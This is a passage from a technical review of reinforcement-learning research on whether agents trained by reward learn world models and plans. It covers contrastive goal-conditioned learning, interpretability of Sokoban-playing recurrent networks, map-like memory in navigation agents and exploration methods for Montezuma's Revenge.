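- if τ > 0, it is the expected value of the best next action, with the countdown reduced to τ − 1.

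At τ = 0, a value of zero means that the action leads exactly to the goal g, so the function is an implicit one-step model. At larger τ, it predicts the result of several steps without predicting the states in between. Every recorded transition can be used to train it for every goal and every value of τ.

The agent can pick the action with the highest value for its goal. It can also plan by looking for a final state that the task rewards and the value function rates as reachable. On five simulated robot tasks, the method learned at least as fast as a conventional model-based method, and its final policies were at least as good as those of the model-free methods. But its reward was based on the distance to the goal, which is a dense reward, so these results show what a goal-conditioned value function can contain without showing that sparse reward would produce it.

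C-learning deals with a different problem. Where positions vary continuously and movement is a little random, the chance of landing on an exact point is zero, and without relabelling the correct value is zero everywhere. Relabelling produces values above zero, but in the C-learning paper Eysenbach and colleagues show that these are neither expected rewards nor probability densities, and say it is unclear what they measure. Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell whether a state came from the agent's future or from a random point in its experience. If C is the classifier's estimate that g is a future state, then ideally

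C / (1 − C) = (density of g in the agent's future) / (density of g in general).

An output of 0.8 means that g is four times as common after this action as it is overall. The agent picks the action with the highest output.

They also compared the C-learning classifier with a one-step model on a simulated walking robot. To predict many steps ahead, the one-step model had to use its own predictions as inputs. It was accurate over short horizons, but its errors grew over longer ones, while C-learning stayed accurate. A value function can therefore predict the distant future better than a one-step model, even though it doesn't predict the steps in between.

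Contrastive reinforcement learning simplifies this further. One network turns the current state and action into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state into a list ψ(g). Training raises the inner product φ(s, a) · ψ(g) for states that came later in the same episode and lowers it for states from elsewhere. At the optimum,

exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(g)) = Q(s, a, g) / p(g),

where p(g) is how common g is overall. Since p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the largest inner product also has the largest Q. This Q describes the average behaviour that produced the data, not the behaviour of an agent trying to reach g.

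The calculation uses no reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that relabelling is itself a reinforcement-learning algorithm, though others had treated it as an addition to one. Their method was the only one in their comparison to solve a task in which a robot arm moves an object from one bin to another. An agent with an explicit model of future states did best at walking through a maze, probably because it had to predict only a position on a floor plan.

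### Exploring toward one goal

Relabelling lets an agent learn from the states it reaches, but it doesn't explain why the agent would ever reach a distant goal. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a contrastive agent one hard goal to pursue in every episode, with no reward, demonstrations or easier goals. In three of the four tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins, or insert a peg into a hole. The fourth task was a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes on any of the arm tasks, or in 400,000 episodes in the maze.

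The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. Before its first success, it learned to move its hand, then to push objects, then to pick them up. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Agents that practised on a range of goals chosen by people, from easy to hard, did considerably worse.

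Liu and colleagues had expected the method to explore badly, because the value function has no information about a goal that the agent has never reached. The agent pursued only one goal while collecting data, but the algorithm trained the policy using many states from past episodes as goals. Performance fell when the researchers removed this variety.

It would be natural to see this behaviour as planning, since the arm seems to work through the steps that the task requires. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, give a simpler explanation. They prove that, under an assumption about how training aligns the representations, the policy acts as though it received a reward of

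ψ(s) · ψ(g)

for each state s it visits, which measures how similar the network's representations of s and the goal are. At the start of training, all states have similar representations, so every state looks like the goal. Contrastive training then separates the representations of the states the agent has visited, and those on failed routes lose their resemblance to the goal. The agent moves on to places that still resemble it. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to it, and the agent keeps returning.

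This process of elimination doesn't require the agent to foresee anything. The explanation predicts that the agent will head for states that look like the goal, even if they are far from it, and avoid states that look different, even if they are close to it. Bastankhah and colleagues report that experiments confirmed this. They also reproduced the exploration with simple tables in place of neural networks, both in a maze and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. They attribute the exploration to low-rank representations, which describe the states with fewer numbers than there are states.

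*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues, working on networks of 1,000 layers, found that adding depth makes contrastive agents better at reaching their goals. A deeper network has more layers in which to work through several steps internally, but better performance alone doesn't show that it does so.

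### Longer journeys

If a goal-conditioned value function works as a world model, it should help an agent reach goals much further away than those it usually trains on. It should also allow stitching, or combining parts of different past episodes. If one episode went from square 1 to square 3 and another from 3 to 4, a planner with a one-step model could join them at square 3. Contrastive learning takes its examples of future states from single episodes, so it would have no example of getting from 1 to 4 and would have to rely on the network to generalise.

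Evidence on stitching is indirect. Eysenbach and colleagues tested contrastive learning by training agents on a fixed set of recorded journeys through mazes. On the two versions of the largest maze, the contrastive agent succeeded 49% and 54% of the time. IQL, an algorithm that passes value estimates from one recorded state to the next and so could stitch separate journeys together, succeeded 40% and 48% of the time. But IQL did not use relabelled goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stitching.

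Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, tested distance estimates more cleanly by adding an explicit planner to an already trained agent. The agent received a reward of −1 per step until it reached the goal, so the value of a state was minus the number of steps to the goal. The planner treated past observations as points on a map and used the value function to estimate the distance between each pair. It connected the pairs that seemed close together, found the shortest route and gave the policy the first point on that route as its goal. A route could join observations from different episodes.

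The agent trained on images from 100 simulated houses and was tested in 22 new ones, where the planner had 1,000 random observations of each house. With the planner, the agent reached almost 80% of goals that were 10 steps away and 40% of those 20 steps away. Without it, the same policy reached fewer than 20% of the goals at 10 steps and almost none at 20.

The value function's short-distance estimates were therefore accurate enough for a planner to string together into long journeys, but an agent that followed the values directly could not use them this way. If following the values already amounted to planning, adding a planner should have helped much less. Training may have widened the gap between the agent with the planner and the agent without it, since 80% of the practice goals were within four steps. The planner also depended on good distance estimates, because if the estimate for two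 distant places was too short, it would route the agent through a connection that didn't exist. Averaging several value networks reduced such errors and raised success on goals at least 10 steps away by 10 to 20%.

C-Slerp, the method of Park, Son and colleagues, adds a planner to contrastive learning. It interpolates between the network's representations of the current state and the final goal to get a series of intermediate goals, and uses more of them when the final goal seems further away. It learned to stack eight cubes by applying forces to them directly, and five when it had to use a gripper. Ordinary contrastive learning did about as well with two cubes but fell behind as the towers grew. With a fixed number of intermediate goals, including zero, the agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower.

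These results agree with those from the houses, but they are weaker evidence about what the value function can do alone. C-Slerp used its planner throughout training, so the planner also affected what experience the agent collected. In mazes with a single distant goal, C-Slerp succeeded more often than every other method, and Park and colleagues conclude that the intermediate goals also help with exploration.

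### Where the signal comes from

In hindsight experience replay, the agent learns almost nothing from the original task reward before its first real success, because every step of every failed episode receives the same reward. Until then, it learns mainly from relabelled copies of those episodes. Contrastive learning doesn't use a reward, and the agents that Liu and colleagues trained never received one. In their experiments, the task determined where the agent went to collect data, but the training signal came from the states it reached.

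With relabelling, the agent no longer has to go without feedback, because every state it reaches counts as a success for some goal. This undermines the argument from sparse reward, which relies on a lack of feedback to rule out simpler solutions, even though the reward for each goal taken separately is still sparse. Relabelling also in effect trains the agent to predict which states follow which actions. If the resulting value function resembles a world model, that prediction task is the obvious reason, so these agents count against the source premise.

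Choosing actions with such a value function is also not planning, at least by Bush and colleagues' definition, which requires an agent to form sequences of future actions. An agent that compares Q for each available move compares predicted consequences, but it considers only the next move and leaves later ones to its policy. A contrastive agent may not even make that comparison, because its policy network outputs an action directly and uses the value function only during training. Search on the replay buffer does plan, and C-Slerp forms a sequence of intermediate goals, but in both cases the designers wrote the procedure.

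Like the habits learned in the key task, such a value function adapts poorly when the world changes. Suppose a wall goes up between squares 2 and 3 of the chain. A planner with a one-step model has to correct only two facts, the results of moving right from 2 and left from 3, and can then work out that square 4 is unreachable from square 1. With a value function, further training has to correct the estimates for every journey that used to cross between those squares. Until it does, an agent in square 1 with square 4 as its goal will keep walking into the wall.

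## Plans and maps inside agents trained by reward

Relabelling itself pushes a network toward prediction, so a cleaner test of the discovery premise starts with a network that has no built-in model, search procedure or prediction task. Researchers train it to earn reward, then look inside it for plans. The most detailed work of this kind uses the puzzle game Sokoban.

### A network with the board laid out inside it

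In the version of Sokoban that researchers use, the player moves around an eight-by-eight grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to play this game. The DRC is recurrent, meaning it carries numbers forward from one move to the next as memory. This memory is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. Each layer updates a square using small filters that cover only nearby squares, plus a rough summary of the whole board. The standard version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. A final block turns the result into a probability for each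 move and an estimate of the return.

This design doesn't specify how boxes move, and the network isn't trained to predict the next board. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. An agent with an explicit learned model solved 84%, and a recurrent network whose memory had no grid layout solved 74%.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. To test whether the agent made good use of extra time, they forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more rounds of computation on the same picture. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the network without the grid layout did not improve. A planner would benefit from extra time, but so might a large set of learned rules that takes a few rounds to settle on an answer.

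### Reading the routes

To tell these apart, Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels, and examined its activations. They looked for separate evidence of each of their three conditions for planning: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them.

For the first condition, they used finished episodes to give every square of the board two labels. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other was the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either label could instead be "never". They then trained linear probes to predict each square's labels from the 32 numbers that a layer stored for it.

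The probes were scored with F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect probe. In the second layer, the probe for box pushes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A probe given the raw contents of the square scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Adding the eight surrounding squares raised this only to about 0.4. The network had therefore worked out the routes itself, since an equally simple probe could not read them off the input.

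The decoded directions, drawn on the board, form connected arrows from boxes to targets. The network doesn't seem to store its plan as a timed list of moves, because probes for facts such as the move three steps ahead did only slightly better on the activations than on the raw board.

The evidence for evaluation is weaker, because much of it comes from individual levels. In one, the arrows first followed an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked. In another, the network changed which target it had assigned to a box. Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for five steps and found that the arrows predicted its later actions steadily better. A planner correcting its mistakes would show this improvement, but any computation that converges on an answer would show a similar one.

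### Changing the routes

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these routes by editing them and watching what it did. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without edits, the agent took the short way. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short way, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way.

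An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. Edits to the third layer succeeded in 98.8% of the levels about walking and 80.6% of those about pushing, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random patterns of similar size. The decoded arrows also changed along the rest of the route, so the edits seem to have altered the plan as well as the next move.

In another set of levels, a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box that the agent also had to move stood at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target sealed the corridor. The agent failed all 200 of these levels when it acted immediately, but solved most of them when it first stood still for a few steps. Bush and colleagues produced some of the same benefit without the extra time by writing part of the correct route into the agent's activations.

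These results meet the strictest of the three standards for a world model, since the agent has information about the consequences of its actions and uses it to choose among them. However, the edits are less reliable on ordinary levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another DRC and tested it on the hardest standard levels. Their probe for box pushes predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. But when they edited the activations to send a box in a chosen direction, the agent pushed it that way only 49.3% of the time. It often didn't make pushes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked.

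### Pacing before the first push

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box. This made no progress on the level, and each step slightly reduced the agent's reward. Most of the circles began in the first five steps of a level.

They concluded that the agent circled to give itself more time to improve its plan. The decoded plan was worse when a circle began than at comparable moments elsewhere (F1 of 0.51 against 0.68), and it improved about 60% faster per step while the agent circled. When they forced the agent to stand still for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the network with an added option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The agent used this option more as the penalty shrank, while the total number of steps it spent waiting or circling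 stayed roughly constant.

This is useful evidence for the discovery premise. Reward training had led the agent to find the routes and to accept a small immediate loss for more time to work on them. On levels where extra thinking time made the difference, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

### How a route grows

The same group later identified much of the mechanism. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected each of the 2024 network's 96 channels. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. The group found that 59 channels held routes and called these path channels. For example, one is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

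The network builds a route in four stages:

1. Filters that respond to the picture activate path channels beside the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other filters, the plan extension kernels, spread this activity one square at a time, forward from each box and backward from each target. They favour straight lines but can also turn a corner.
3. Walls produce negative activity. The same filters carry it back along a route that has run into a wall and erase the last part, which lets another route grow in its place.
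4. Where two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the more active one wins.

The extension filters contain part of a model of the game. For example, in the channel for rightward pushes, a filter that spreads activity to the right encodes that such a push moves a box one square to the right, although the network was not trained to predict this. Some path channels mainly represent moves in the distant future, so the network can store a later push across a square that another box has to cross first.

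To test whether the network relied on these path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

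They also tested how failed routes are erased. Where a route had faded next to a square with negative activity, they made that activity positive. For the long-range channels, this stopped the route from fading 85.1% of the time.

Understanding the mechanism let the researchers repair one of the network's failures. The network, trained on small boards, could not solve zigzag corridors on boards of 16 by 16 or larger, because activity faded along long routes. Multiplying the recurrent filters by 1.2 let it solve these corridors on boards of up to 25 by 25, with no further training. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and filters.

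Editing the path channels directly also worked better than editing through probes. The table compares the attempts, though what counted as success differed.

| Edit | Levels | Success means | Agent movement | Box movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe patterns, Bush and colleagues | Hand-made, with two routes | Solving the level by the longer route | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Probe patterns, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) | Hard | The one chosen change of direction | 7.1% | 49.3% |
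| The same | Hard | Any alternative direction | 20.7% | 82.5% |
| Path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) | Standard | Any alternative action | 53.2% | 86.3% |

The figures for agent movement are low partly because the tests included moves when the agent was pushing a box, and those channels affect the next move only when it isn't pushing one.

### Planning or good heuristics

Whether this counts as planning depends on how much comparison between plans the definition requires. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one, which they defined as generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and picking the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, because they found no record in the network of how good each plan was, and the levels that took the network longer were not the ones where A*, a standard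 search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

The later findings weaken that conclusion, since two routes for the same box can be active at once and compete. But the competition is crude because the network has no measure of route length. It normally takes short routes because all routes grow at the same speed and short ones connect first. When Taufeeque and colleagues loaded the network's memory with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. A planner that counted the steps would have chosen the shorter route.

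One could therefore reasonably describe the DRC as a set of local rules, applied repeatedly, that happen to produce good routes. Some of its behavior is hard to describe any other way. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the plan for no apparent reason, and nobody has explained what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

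Even so, the heuristic description includes most of what the discovery premise requires. The rules operate on possible future pushes, reject those that the walls make impossible and settle on a route before the agent acts. A conventional route-finding program also consists of simple local rules applied many times. The DRC meets Bush and colleagues' definition, but it mostly evaluates whether a route is possible rather than how much reward it would bring.

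### What the reward paid for

None of these networks learned from sparse reward. Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues used the same scheme:

- −0.01 for every step
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target
- −1 for pushing a box off a target
- +10 for getting all four boxes onto targets

An episode lasted at most 120 steps. A typical solution takes about 30 moves and earns 13.7 before discounting. An agent that places three boxes and then gets stuck until time runs out earns 1.8, and one that places none earns −1.2. Training could therefore improve a policy long before the policy solved a level. If the only reward had been the final 10, both failing agents would have earned the same.

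Foresight helps in Sokoban mainly because some moves are irreversible. At the corridor with the trap, the dense reward encourages the mistake, since pushing the first box onto its target immediately gives a reward of 1. But doing so seals the corridor and loses the completion bonus, so the agent does better to wait. With Bush and colleagues' discount of 0.97 per step, a bonus of 10 that is 30 steps away is worth about 4. A planner still emerged here under dense reward, although the argument from sparse reward implies that frequent feedback should favour short-sighted solutions.

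The number of training levels also mattered. The full set had 900,000, too many to memorise move by move. Guez and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of 10,000 and 1,000 levels, and those with 1,000 solved a smaller share even of their own training levels. Guez and colleagues think that a large set provides a natural curriculum, because it contains enough easy levels for the network to start on. If so, variety helped the agent reach the reward as well as making memorisation useless, much as it did in Vastola and Rajan's pursuit model.

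The architecture partly explains these results. Routes on a grid fit easily into a memory shaped like a grid, and filters that cover neighbouring squares suit a game in which boxes move one square at a time. This advantage isn't essential, since Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same routes in a network with no recurrent memory, where the routes became more accurate from layer to layer. They also found weaker signs in a DRC that played a version of Pac-Man, where rewards are denser still because the agent gets one for every piece of food.

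Guez and colleagues trained the DRC on one task that comes closer to sparse reward. The agent had to cross a 32-by-32 grid to reach a goal, which gave a reward of 1. Touching an obstacle gave a reward of -1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave -0.01. The DRC solved 99% of these grids after ten million steps, and a plain image-processing network solved 90%. They reported only how well the agents performed, so the result shows that the DRC can learn from such a reward but doesn't show whether it learned to plan.

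The Sokoban result supports the discovery premise and part of the source premise, because training on reward produced a planning mechanism with no prediction loss and no model in the algorithm. But the setup also included partial credit, irreversible moves, a huge variety of levels and a helpful architecture, so the result can't be attributed to sparse rewards.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

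Agents trained to navigate houses provide evidence about maps. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. Each agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, so it had to infer a collision from a forward step that moved it less than usual. Its memory was an ordinary recurrent network with no spatial layout.

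These agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts in houses they had never visited. Without memory, they almost never reached it. Their success kept improving as their memory was lengthened, up to about 1,000 past steps, so they were using much more than their last few collisions.

Wijmans and colleagues then let one agent travel from a start to a goal, and gave its final memory to a second agent trained to use such memories. The second agent was set the same journey. On a measure of efficiency relative to the shortest path, which counts failures as zero, the first agent scored 62.9% and the second scored 85.0%. The second agent cut out detours and took shortcuts, and it did equally well on the return journey. It scored 13 points higher than agents that started with an empty memory or a memory from an untrained network.

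A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the agent's memory. The predicted free space overlapped the true free space by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent. The plans sometimes included walls the agent had never touched. Some of that detail must have come from the drawing network, which had learned what houses usually look like.

This is good evidence for a map in the second sense, information that a simple enough decoder can recover from the activations. It only suggests that the first agent uses the map. The transplant shows that another agent can use the memory, but nobody edited a wall in the map to see whether the first agent would walk around it. A less map-like record might explain much of the result. The agents tended to forget loops and dead ends, and a memory of the route without them would also help on a second trip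 in either direction. But Wijmans and colleagues also report shortcuts through places the first agent had not visited, which such a memory would explain less easily.

The reward was dense here as well, with one term for progress toward the goal and another for reaching it, and there were no auxiliary losses. The more informative comparisons kept the task and changed the agent's surroundings or senses. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths, succeeding every time in that house and failing every time in new ones. When they gave agents a depth camera, they found no convincing evidence of a floor plan in memory. They suggest that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. This resembles the argument from sparse reward, but in these experiments unfamiliar houses and poor senses ruled out the easier solutions.

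### Foragers trained to know where they are

A study of foraging agents shows how easily an auxiliary loss can replace reward as the explanation for agents' behavior. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) placed agents in a 96-by-96 world where they could see only a 9-by-11 window. The agents had to sleep, escape predators, and find cows to eat and lakes to drink from. They first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. Their choice depended on how recently they had visited a place and how many predators they had met there.

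Food was scarce, but reward was not. On every step the agent received

0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)),

where sign is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. An agent with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5 per step, and one with all four below 5 loses 0.3. The paper describes the reward as positive only when all four levels are high, but by this formula an agent with two high and two low still earns 0.1. Either way, the agent gets continual feedback about its condition.

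Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode the agent's past and future positions from the network's memory, up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction. They interpret this as evidence of implicit planning without a world model. But they had also trained the network to report its position relative to its starting point, and when they removed this auxiliary loss, decoding accuracy fell to chance. The agents also performed worse in large worlds, though not in small ones. In this case reward alone did not produce the decodable map, even though a map would have increased the agents' reward in large worlds.

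Being able to decode an agent's future positions is weak evidence that it plans. If an agent knows where it is and tends to follow regular loops, its state predicts where it will be next, whether or not it has considered any alternatives. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not edit the decoded positions to see whether the agent would change course. The agent's direct returns to food are more suggestive of planning, but a remembered direction and a few rules about when to leave could also produce them.

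### Withholding observations

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Ha and Metz (2019) restricted the agent's observations rather than its reward. On many steps, they replaced the policy's real observation with the output of a second network. They trained both networks only for the task's reward, with no loss for predicting correctly. The second network still learned to act as a predictor, because the policy did badly when the substitute observations were misleading.

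This is a clear case of an agent learning a world model from reward and using it, since it has no other information to act on during the hidden steps. It is weaker evidence that world models arise unprompted, because the designers had provided a separate network whose output replaced an observation, and training only had to make that output useful. The agent also doesn't need to compare possible futures, since a good guess about the present is enough for a policy that simply reacts.

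As with the blind agents, the reason to build a model was missing information. An agent that can't see its surroundings has to remember or predict them, however often it gets a reward. Sparse reward doesn't create this need by itself, because an agent may still see the whole board when rewards are rare.

None of these groups trained the same network on dense and sparse versions of one reward and then compared the plans inside. The closest comparison is unplanned. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 per step, ten times that of Bush and colleagues, and both groups found internal representations of routes across the board. Both also kept the rewards for individual boxes, which a real test would have to remove. Sokoban would suit such a test well, since the probes already exist and nearly finished levels could give an agent its first successes.

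## Where the planning sits in hard-exploration successes

The Sokoban agents learned to plan, but they received rewards often. Other agents have succeeded where rewards are rare, most famously in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. If sparse reward selects for planning, these agents should plan, and they should have learned to do so from the game's reward. Checking this requires identifying which mechanism found the reward in each system and whether it still operates when the trained agent plays.

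### A game that rarely gives points

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms, collecting keys and treasure and avoiding traps and enemies. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that an agent pressing buttons at random earns points about once in half a million steps.

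Early deep-learning agents learned to play many Atari games well but averaged close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts it among the games that need long-range planning, because long stretches bring no reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points to a simpler difficulty, which is that random play rarely reaches a reward. It finds the first key every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room every few million, so an agent with enough experience will meet the reward.

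An agent using PPO, a standard algorithm for adjusting a policy, trained on 1.97 billion frames of the game with no help exploring. At Salimans and Chen's rate, random play over that many frames would earn points about a thousand times. The agent averaged 2,497 points, about half the average human score of 4,753. That much experience was therefore enough for the agent to find rewards but not to play well.

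### Paying for unfamiliar screens

Most attempts to do better added an intrinsic reward for novelty. If the agent has visited a state N times, the algorithm might add a bonus proportional to 1/√N, which is larger for less familiar states. But an Atari agent seldom sees exactly the same screen twice, so N is nearly always zero.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced N with an estimate that they call a pseudo-count. They used a density model, which estimates how probable a screen is, given all the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability it gives to a screen, and ρ′ the probability it gives after seeing that screen once more. If the model were simply counting, these would equal N̂/n̂ and (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1), where N̂ is the count for this screen and n̂ the total. Solving the two equations gives

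N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If one more sighting of a screen raises the model's probability for it from 0.0100 to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is 1. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99, because the sighting hardly changed the model's estimate. A screen the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to get through 15 rooms consistently, and one run went on to score 6,600 points. The density model assigns a probability to each screen regardless of order, so it doesn't represent what an action leads to. Bellemare and colleagues stress this difference from a forward model, which predicts the next state, and consider it an advantage that their method doesn't need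 one.

Random network distillation, the method that Burda and colleagues introduced, measures novelty by prediction error. One network, f, has fixed random weights and turns a screen x into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error,

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

which is small for screens like those the agent has often seen and larger for unfamiliar ones. With this bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level.

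The second network predicts only arbitrary features of the current screen. Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus based on a real forward model, which predicted features of the next screen from the current screen and the action. That agent scored 400 points, far fewer than the agent without a bonus. The cause was "sticky actions", the game's rule of sometimes repeating the agent's previous action at random so that an agent can't succeed by memorising button presses. At the boundary between two rooms, the model could not predict whether the next step would take the agent across. The agent went back and forth there because the model's prediction error never shrank and the bonus kept coming. So a model of the consequences of actions was no advantage here, although the agent used it only to calculate a bonus and never to plan.

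Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, without the game's reward. These agents still found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In one version of the experiment, four of the five runs had a best episode worth 6,700 points, though the agents did not keep repeating such episodes. The agents picked up keys because keys open the way to new screens. The sparse reward can't have selected anything these agents learned about the game, since they never received it.

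The game's reward did matter in the full system. Performance improved greatly when Burda and colleagues raised that reward's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 per step, so that a reward 300 steps away counted for 74% of its value instead of 5%.

Comparisons between such systems are hard to interpret, because each paper tends to change the learning algorithm and the amount of training along with the bonus. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) changed only the bonus. In their setting, the newer bonuses gave no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or on a standard set of seven hard-exploration games, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from other parts of the systems. On easier games, bonuses sometimes did worse than ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes its highest-rated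 action but occasionally picks one at random. This suggests that a bonus does not help learning in general, and can distract an agent that would have found plenty of reward without it.

Never Give Up, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2020, measures novelty over two time scales. It gives the agent a bonus for reaching screens unlike those already seen in the current episode, and a larger one if the screens are also unfamiliar across all of training, as measured by random network distillation. It compares screens using a network trained to infer the agent's action from two successive screens, so the comparison concentrates on things the agent can affect. The system learns a family of policies that weight the bonus differently.

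Agent57, from the same group and year, added a meta-controller that learns which of these policies to run. The agent beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, though mostly deterministic conditions made the games easier. The meta-controller chooses between whole policies by comparing the returns they have earned in the past. It doesn't predict what an action would lead to in the game.

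### Search outside the policy

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, identify two weaknesses in earlier exploration methods. An agent can lose track of a promising area before it has finished exploring it, and the random actions that help it explore can stop it from getting back there. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and repeats four steps:

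1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring the more promising ones.
2. Return there by restoring a saved state of the game simulator.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous one 95% of the time so that the player keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with the best route found to each.

A "place" is a group of screens that look alike after the algorithm shrinks them to coarse grey images. This process needs no policy, and on Montezuma's Revenge it found routes that scored 24,758 points on average.

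Such a route is a list of button presses, which fails if anything goes slightly differently. A second phase therefore trains a policy using a method that Salimans and Chen had applied to a human demonstration. The agent starts near the end of a stored route and learns to finish from there through reinforcement learning. The algorithm then moves the starting point back until the agent can play from the beginning. The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points with sticky actions, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier system.

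Go-Explore also succeeded on a simulated robot task that rewarded only putting an object on the correct shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a novelty bonus found none either, even though it used the same hand-made description of places as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found solutions, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

A newer method, from *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026), also separates the search from the policy. It runs many copies of the game at once, and each copy mostly repeats one random action for a few steps. If the player dies, that copy restarts from the surviving copy with the highest score. Ties go to the copy with the least familiar screen, as measured by random network distillation. The search found routes worth 98,249 points on average, and the policies trained on those routes averaged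 196,312. The paper lists a score of 9,429 for MEME, the successor to Agent57.

### What the trained agents keep

| System | What directs exploration | What predicts | What searches through the game | What remains after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | A bonus for rare screens | A value function; a density model rates single screens | Nothing | The value network |
| Random network distillation | A bonus for prediction error | A value function; a second network predicts features of the current screen | Nothing | The policy network |
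| Never Give Up and Agent57 | A bonus for screens new to the episode and to training | A value function; a network infers past actions | Nothing; Agent57 chooses among policies | A recurrent value network |
| Go-Explore | The archive and the rules for choosing from it | Nothing, since the simulator supplies real outcomes | The archive loop | The policy network |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | Score, then unfamiliarity | Nothing about the future; the simulator supplies outcomes | The population of game copies | The policy network |

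In the systems that search through the game, the designers wrote the search procedure, and it stops running when exploration ends. The networks in the last column could still have learned to plan, as the Sokoban agents did. These studies measured scores and counted rooms but didn't probe the networks, so they don't show whether this happened.

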